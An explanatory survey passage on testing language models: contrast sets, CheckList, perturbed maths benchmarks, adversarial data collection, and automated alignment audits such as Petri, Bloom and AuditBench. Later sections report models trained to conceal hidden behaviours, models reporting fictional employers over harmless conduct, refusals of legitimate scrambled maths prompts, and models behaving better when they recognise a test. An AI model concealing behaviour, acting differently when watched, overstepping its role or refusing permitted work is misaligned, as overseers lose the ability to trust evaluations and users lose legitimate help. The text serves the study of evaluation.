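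The researchers did this for ten datasets, and the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table shows six of the datasets, with scores in percent on each one's usual measure. The "all versions right" column gives the share of cases in which the model got the original and every edit right. The researchers also tested themselves on four datasets, using examples that someone else had edited.

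| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | All versions right | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM, arguments for and against | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref, who a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES, applying a described cause | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |
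| DROP, counting and arithmetic on a text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – |
| English grammar, what a phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – |

Human scores help check whether the model did worse because the edits made the questions harder or the reference answers wrong. On film reviews, people did equally well on the original and edited versions, so difficulty cannot explain the model's 9.6-point drop. On Quoref, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so perhaps almost half of the model's drop came from harder or less clear questions.

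The grammar result shows most clearly what a contrast set can reveal. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks, while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. If the model's successes on the two versions were independent, it would get both right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. It seems to have usually chosen the same reading of "demanded talks with", regardless of the words that followed. An ordinary test set would probably miss this because it rarely contains the same three words with both meanings.

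Most edits took one to three minutes, so an expert needs roughly 17 to 50 hours to make a set of 1,000. The grammar examples took longer, at 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, since the test would then target that model's quirks. They also note that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failing one reveals a weakness, but passing does not prove that the model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

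### CheckList

Contrast sets start from examples that someone has already collected. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, start instead from a list of abilities that a language system ought to have, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. Their method, CheckList, borrows from the way programmers test software, and prompts the developer to test each ability in up to three ways:

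- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as a complaint.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline should leave its sentiment the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" should not make a message more positive.

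The last two kinds of test don't require anyone to know the correct answer for the original message, so developers can run them on unlabeled text from real customers. Examples for the first kind come from templates. A template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", with a list of words for each slot, produces hundreds of sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. The table gives failure rates in percent. In the invariance and directional tests, only changes of more than 0.1 in a service's score counted.

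| Type | Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| Functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Functionality | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| Invariance | Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Invariance | Add a random link or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
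| Directional | Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

Reporting accuracy by group might not have exposed such failures. The research models BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, which made up 18% of their test set. Yet they failed 74.0% and 30.2% of the time on sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Many negated sentences in ordinary reviews contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can score well on them without handling negation properly. HANS exposed the same kind of gap in models that matched words instead of following grammar.

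Few customers write sentences like the one about Tuesday, though, and a failure rate on templates does not estimate how often a system fails in use. If one message in a thousand has this form and the system gets them all wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The invariance results are harder to dismiss because those tests used real messages to airlines, which often contain links and user names.

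Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the three services, which the team had already tested extensively. The team proposed around 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. Some of its ideas were new to the researchers, such as testing hashtags that run words together, like "#IHateYou".

In a second study, 18 people with some experience of language processing spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked as they liked, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the templates. The first group found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing, the second 5.5 and the third 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the list. With such small groups, the further gain from templates could be chance, although templates raised the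 number of examples per test from 5 to 198. A list of abilities can prompt people to test things they would have overlooked, but the list may itself be incomplete. All three services passed simple tests for bias against groups of people, but Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this does not make them fair.

### Maths problems with new names and numbers

Similar tests for newer language models alter maths problems. GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 primary-school word problems. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of its test questions right, but they might have seen those questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

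They also added a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and a small Llama model both subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
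|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. The smaller drops, from new names and numbers, support this only weakly. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, but their significance test treated the original score as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova and colleagues criticised the statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that the drops would not be statistically significant on their critics' assumptions.

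Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Their analysis allows some templates to be harder than others. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer to a question from template $k$, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=u_k+\beta V+\delta\sum\log_{10}n .$$

Here $u_k$ is how easy the template is, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and the sum covers the whole numbers $n$ in the question. Without the last term, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which apparently made the questions slightly harder. Adding the last term to allow for this explained half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers were too small to matter, since two of their models could add numbers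 of up to four digits almost perfectly.

The much larger drops from irrelevant clauses need a different explanation, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun of the test, found one in the clauses themselves. Apple had not released this part of the original test, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new clauses. With these added, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 again did much worse. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, a player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plausibly changes the score. On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

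With 117 questions, the rerun could have missed a drop of a few points, but not one of 30 points. A more serious concern is that a language model did the filtering and may have kept the clauses that are easy for such models to ignore. But when a second model did the filtering and kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake from 2024, because small kiwis clearly still count toward a total number of kiwis. The rerun is good evidence that the newer models handle clearly irrelevant details, but it cannot show how much of the original drop was due to unclear questions.

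### Harder edits and stranger ones

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates edits that keep a problem's method of solution from edits that change it. Twelve graduate students edited 279 difficult competition problems in both ways. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the harder version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the probability that each after the first is sitting next to the previous presenter is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the harder version in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the other attempts, it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

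OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. All 18 models did clearly worse on the hard versions. But those versions are harder by design, and Huang and colleagues report no human scores on them, so the added difficulty alone could explain the drop. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) raises the same problem about new benchmarks in general. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors on problems it could solve in an easier form. Of those errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying a remembered method where it no longer worked.

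Tests from 2026 suggest that simple edits no longer reduce good models' accuracy much. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned in words. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered the worked steps supplied with a problem rather than the problem itself, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost no accuracy when steps were missing or unnecessary.

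Other edits still cause large drops. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typing errors to questions, and GPT-5.4 in "Thinking" mode lost an average of 14.7 points. *A2RBench* (2026) replaced the symbols in abstract puzzles with unfamiliar ones. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had similar overall accuracy (40.9% and 39.0%), but Gemini lost 4.6 points with the new symbols and GPT-5 lost 17.7. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures may be out of date.

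Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or alternating the words of two problems, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the changes well, but some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the prompts. Those refusals count as wrong answers, though they are weak evidence about its mathematical ability. Answers that hit the length limit also count as wrong, and a model is more likely to reach that limit if it first has to unscramble the question.

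*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes artificial encodings, such as a maths problem with every word reversed, from natural variation, such as typing errors. People often make typing errors but almost never reverse every word, so a developer deciding whether to release a compressed copy should worry more about failures caused by typing errors. A failure on reversed text may still help a researcher understand how a model works.

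### Training on the test

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data. MATH-Perturb shows the possible effect by editing problems from both the training and test portions of the original dataset. MetaMath, an open model built for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training portion but only 7.3% after simple edits. On problems from the test portion, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after, so its apparent skill on the training problems was almost entirely memorization.

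Templates help because a program can generate new numbers for every test, but a developer can also train a model on problems from similar templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated problems, each with one extra step, using different templates from those in the test. Its score on new problems with one extra step rose slightly, but its score on problems with two extra steps fell.

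## Tests that adapt to the model

A fixed test covers only the weaknesses its makers thought of. In an adaptive test, the model's earlier answers determine which questions come next, so a tester who finds one failure can look for more like it.

Suppose a tester gives a sentiment classifier 20 short reviews, and it labels "The soup was not bad" as a complaint. The tester confirms that the label is wrong, then writes variants such as "The soup was never bad" and "Nobody disliked the soup". If the classifier fails on "not" and "never" but handles "nobody", the next batch contains more sentences with "not" and "never". Once the tester has found enough failures, the developer trains the classifier on some of them. The tester then tries new sentences to check whether the repair fixed the general problem or only the sentences used in training, and whether it broke anything else. A CheckList template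 could produce the same sentences, but only if someone already suspected that the classifier had trouble with negation.

### People who try to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to look for examples the model got wrong. As in MNLI, the model had to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. Each worker received a passage and a target label, such as "contradicts", and wrote a statement that fitted the label but might fool the model. The worker saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and could try up to five times (ten in later rounds). When the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new examples and started another round against it.

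| Round | Model attacked | Examples | Confirmed model errors | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | about 19,000 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | about 47,000 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training data | about 103,000 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, and the third added news, fiction and other kinds of text. In the third round, the model's error rate on Wikipedia passages was 6.92%. The models had probably improved, but part of the drop in error rate after the first round may come from the rule change, since workers who can try ten times spend more attempts on the passages where the model is hardest to fool.

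*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website with four tasks. Confirmed error rates were between 33% and 35% for language inference, question answering and sentiment, and 43.9% for hate speech. Nie and colleagues report an error rate of only 9.5% over all three rounds of language inference, on nearly all the same examples, so the two papers probably counted errors differently. The hate speech project retrained its model after each of four rounds, and the last model scored 94% on a separate fixed test, so retraining helped with more than the sentences that had fooled earlier versions. The method costs more than ordinary data collection, at about $1 per example for Adversarial NLI compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two older datasets.

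### Tests written with a language model's help

People write tests slowly and run out of ideas. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe AdaTest, which has a language model write the tests. In the inner loop, the language model proposes tests, and the user discards the invalid ones, sorts the rest into topics and steers the next proposals. In the outer loop, the developer fixes the bugs, for instance by fine-tuning, and the user resumes testing. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that, in experiments on eight tasks, AdaTest made expert and non-expert users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs than existing methods did. How much a developer gains depends on whether the extra failures are new bugs or variants of one bug.

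*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a similar tool for images. The user describes a group of images in words, and the tool uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. The user marks the classifier's mistakes, and the tool fetches more pictures like them. With 100 retrievals in each of 12 topics, AdaVision found more failures than a version that ignored earlier results. Fine-tuning on the failures improved the classifiers on those topics. Unlike Domino, AdaVision brings in new images, so it can also find coverage failures.

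### One model auditing another

Since 2025, developers have also used language models to do the testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a tool called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to explore. A language model called the auditor then converses with the model being tested, called the target. The auditor plays the user and simulates the target's environment, including the results of any software tools the target tries to use. A third model, the judge, then scores the conversation.

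The auditor reads each reply before choosing its next message, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a user who seems to be entering a manic episode and wants help with a drastic plan. If the target urges caution, the auditor can go back and describe the plan more mildly, to see whether the caution depended on a few alarming words. The target keeps no record of the abandoned conversation, but the auditor does, so the auditor can compare several approaches from the same starting point.

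The judge scores each behaviour from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support the score. It also rates the audit on criteria such as whether the scenario was plausible and whether the auditor carried it out properly. Meridian Labs advises checking these audit ratings before trusting the behaviour scores.

In a first open-ended trial on 14 models with 111 seeds, some models reported apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employer to outsiders. Anthropic then tested this behavior by changing one feature of the scenario at a time. Some models sometimes tried to report a company even when its "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

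Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) divide the work in the same way. Petri is for exploring, while their tool, *Bloom*, measures a behaviour that the researcher has already named. Bloom interprets the description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, runs them on the target model, and scores the results. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

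Version 3.0 of Petri includes Bloom. Its release coincided with Anthropic's transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian is a nonprofit, which should make the results more credible to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

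### How much the auditors miss

When an audit finds nothing, the model may have no serious flaw, or the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. To tell these apart, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* recommends auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, a lenient standard, but the investigator succeeded in only 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. Its success rate was 58.0% with the best additional tool and 30.9%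 with summaries of Petri conversations.

If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding the flaw, five runs would find it 89% of the time. Repetition helps less than that because the successes were concentrated on certain behaviours. The investigator identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's weak overall result to its default seeds, which mostly concern opportunities for sabotage. An adaptive test can follow up on what it finds, but its seeds still limit which behaviours it explores.

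Bloom did better on an easier problem. Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to behave oddly in ten ways, and Bloom clearly separated nine of them from the ordinary models. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. But instructed behaviour is probably more blatant than most flaws that arise in training.

The judges also need checking. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, the best of 11 judges tested. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits (2026)* compared three judges with a person on ten conversations each, and one judge agreed with the person on seven. In all three disagreements, the target had edited a comment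 or a document while answering a question. The paper attributes these disagreements to the person misreading the rules. That may be right, but a human check is of little use if every disagreement is resolved in the judge's favor, and ten cases can reveal only large errors.

Results also depend on the auditor. With most auditors, Bloom's scores for one model with a planted oddity were about 6 points higher than for the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 the gap was 1 point. *Audit tools of the trade (2026)* found that GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, used as auditors, produced very different estimates of how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful requests. It recommends trying several auditors before a full study.

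### Finding failures and counting them

A search for failures shows that they exist but not how often users will encounter them. The 18.33% in the first round of Adversarial NLI depended on how ingenious the workers were, how many tries they had and how well the job paid. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls absolute scores "largely arbitrary" because they depend on how many seeds could elicit a behaviour. Doubling the number of seeds about deception would raise every model's average deception score even if the models stayed the same.

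Comparing models on the same seeds avoids part of this problem, unless the testers chose the questions by attacking one of the models. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary MNLI questions and on the three adversarial test sets. Both models had the same training data, which included no adversarial examples. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (BERT attacked) | Round 2 (RoBERTa attacked) | Round 3 (RoBERTa attacked) |
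|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT scores zero on the first test set because that set contains only questions it got wrong. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MNLI but lower on the two sets that workers built by attacking versions of RoBERTa. For those two sets, Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa trained with different seeds, which kept workers from exploiting the weaknesses of a single copy but still let them exploit weaknesses that all the copies shared.

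In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl also object that a test built only from a model's failures leaves out every skill that model already has, so it no longer measures the whole task. The same problem affects training. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied collection of unfamiliar questions. Kiela and colleagues accept much of this and recommend mixing adversarial with natural examples, attacking several kinds of model at once, and keeping the tests from every round along with good fixed ones.

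A tester can concentrate on likely failures and still recover an unbiased average by recording how likely each example was to be chosen. Kossen and colleagues developed this approach in *Active Testing*, also in 2021. Suppose there are $N$ examples in a pool, and the tester draws $M$ of them, picking example $i$ with probability $q_i$ at each draw. If $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the estimated error rate is

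$$\hat E=\frac1M\sum_{\text{drawn } i}\frac{e_i}{N q_i}.$$

The tester gives less weight to examples they were more likely to pick. For example, a model might be confident about 9,000 of 10,000 customer messages and unsure about the other 1,000. It gets 1% of the first group wrong and 30% of the second, so its true error rate is 3.9%. The tester can check only 200 answers and takes 100 from each group.

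| Group | Messages | Checked | Expected errors | Weight $1/(Nq_i)$ | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsure | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

The raw error rate among the checked messages is 31 in 200, or 15.5%, and the weighted rate is 7.8 in 200, or 3.9%. The standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 points for 200 messages picked at random, so a random sample would need about 370 messages to be as precise. Kossen and colleagues' method predicts where errors are likely, chooses examples one at a time, and adjusts the weights because it never checks the same example twice.

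Reweighting resolves the objection about frequency only when examples are drawn from a fixed pool with known selection probabilities. It doesn't work for an auditor that invents its messages, because those probabilities don't exist. Reweighting also cannot reveal coverage failures.

Very rare behaviour is even harder to count. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which allows 3,000 failures in a million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues in 2025, proposes estimating each prompt's chance of producing a failure. A prompt that gets a good answer almost every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad one, and the highest such chance in a sample rises predictably with the number of prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the highest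 chance is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will fail one time in ten. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. The forecasts assume that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the ones users will send.

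### When a model recognises the test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Many capable models can now recognise tests and may behave better during them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations that it takes to be real and 0.1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the test conversations, the measured rate is

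$$0.6\times0.1\%+0.4\times2\%=0.86\%,$$

less than half the rate in use. Running more tests makes this figure more precise but not more accurate.

Compression could also make such results misleading. If a compressed copy recognised only 40% of the tests and otherwise behaved like the original, its measured rate would be 1.24%. A developer would conclude that compression had made the model less safe, even though its behaviour towards users had not changed.

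Anthropic tried to make Petri's conversations harder to recognise as tests by rewriting the seeds and adding a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. The two changes reduced recognition by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. This figure includes only cases where the model says it suspects a test, so silent recognition may have fallen by more or less. Some models also took less unrequested action after the changes. The conversations suggested that these models had often missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more routine material. A lower rate of bad behaviour in a more realistic test can therefore mean the test has become weaker.

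Newer versions take more of their material from real use. Anthropic gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), tools and code, and Petri 3.0's Dish add-on runs the target inside the software that would surround it in practice. But Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still treat evaluation awareness as a threat to the validity of audits. Reducing that awareness increased misaligned behaviour in those models, so audits that a model recognises probably understate how much it misbehaves. In some other models, concerning behaviour has fallen along with awareness, so developers cannot apply one correction to every model.

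### Searching for disagreements with a compressed copy

Researchers have applied adaptive testing to compressed image classifiers. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, built a tool called DFLARE that looks for images on which a copy and its original disagree. It starts from an image that both classify alike and repeatedly adds noise, blurs it or changes some pixels. To decide which altered image to build on, it computes

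$$H(x)=\frac{|p_f(x)-p_g(x)|}{\delta}+O(x),$$

where $p_f(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give their top answer, and $\delta$ is 0.001. $O(x)$ is 1 if the two models' outputs are unlike any seen earlier in the search and 0 otherwise. DFLARE keeps the new image if its score is at least as high as the best so far. The second term matters when the models' probabilities barely differ. Without it, the search succeeded on only 39% of starting images for one 8-bit network, and with it on all of them.

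DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image for all 21 pairs of models, after an average of 25 altered images. One pair was a ResNet-20 network and its 8-bit copy, which disagreed on only 62 of the 10,000 ordinary test images. But the algorithm sets no limit on how far an image can drift from the original. Tian and colleagues also did not run the same search on a null comparison, such as two dense networks trained from different seeds, which would disagree too, perhaps sooner.

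The length of the search is more informative than its success. When Tian and colleagues altered between 10% and 50% of a network's weights, larger changes led to shorter searches. They also made 13 copies of a VGG-16 network, pruning one layer in each. The copies' accuracy ranged from 86.24% to 86.37%, compared with 86.34% for the original, so accuracy barely distinguished them. DFLARE took much longer to find disagreements when the pruned layer was near the network's output than when it was near the input. The researchers would choose one of the copies pruned near the output. Search length is a reasonable tiebreaker, but like KL it measures distance from the original and cannot distinguish damage from improvement.

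A small extra network, trained to convert the compressed model's output into the original model's answer, corrected at most 48.48% of the disagreements that DFLARE had found.

There is much less evidence for language models. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that a model refuses in one number format and answers in another. On average, they succeeded in 84.0% of attempts between two 16-bit formats and 99.5% between 16-bit and 8-bit integers. The first comparison is close to a null comparison, so finding such a prompt is weak evidence about compression, although the 8-bit searches succeeded more often and were about a third as long. The published Petri and Bloom results compare different models with each other, not a model with its compressed copy.

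A paired audit would run the same prompts on the original model, the copy and a null version, which is the original with a change that should not affect the quality of its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality (2026)*, that change is speculative decoding, which speeds up the model. The first prompts could come from real users. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing (2026)* compared pairs of models on 1,000 such prompts and used a language model to group the differences into patterns. An adaptive audit would then try more prompts like those where the copy differed from the original more than the null version did.

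The prompts have to be identical, which is difficult with an auditor that reacts to each reply. Once the original and the copy answer differently, their conversations diverge and the developer is comparing separate samples. If each model misbehaves in about 10% of its own 100 conversations, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The standard error falls to about 2.2 points if both models answer the same 100 prompts and only 5% of the judgments change. Bloom has a mode that sends fixed single messages to every model, which would suit this stage.

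Searching for only one model's mistakes would also bias the comparison. The larger Cloudflare model and its Q4_K_M copy were almost equally accurate, but a tester who collected only the copy's mistakes would find hundreds of questions where the original did better and none where it did worse. Collecting only the original's mistakes would give the opposite result. The tester should search for disagreements in either direction, then draw a fresh random sample of each suspicious kind of prompt and count the gains and losses in each sample.
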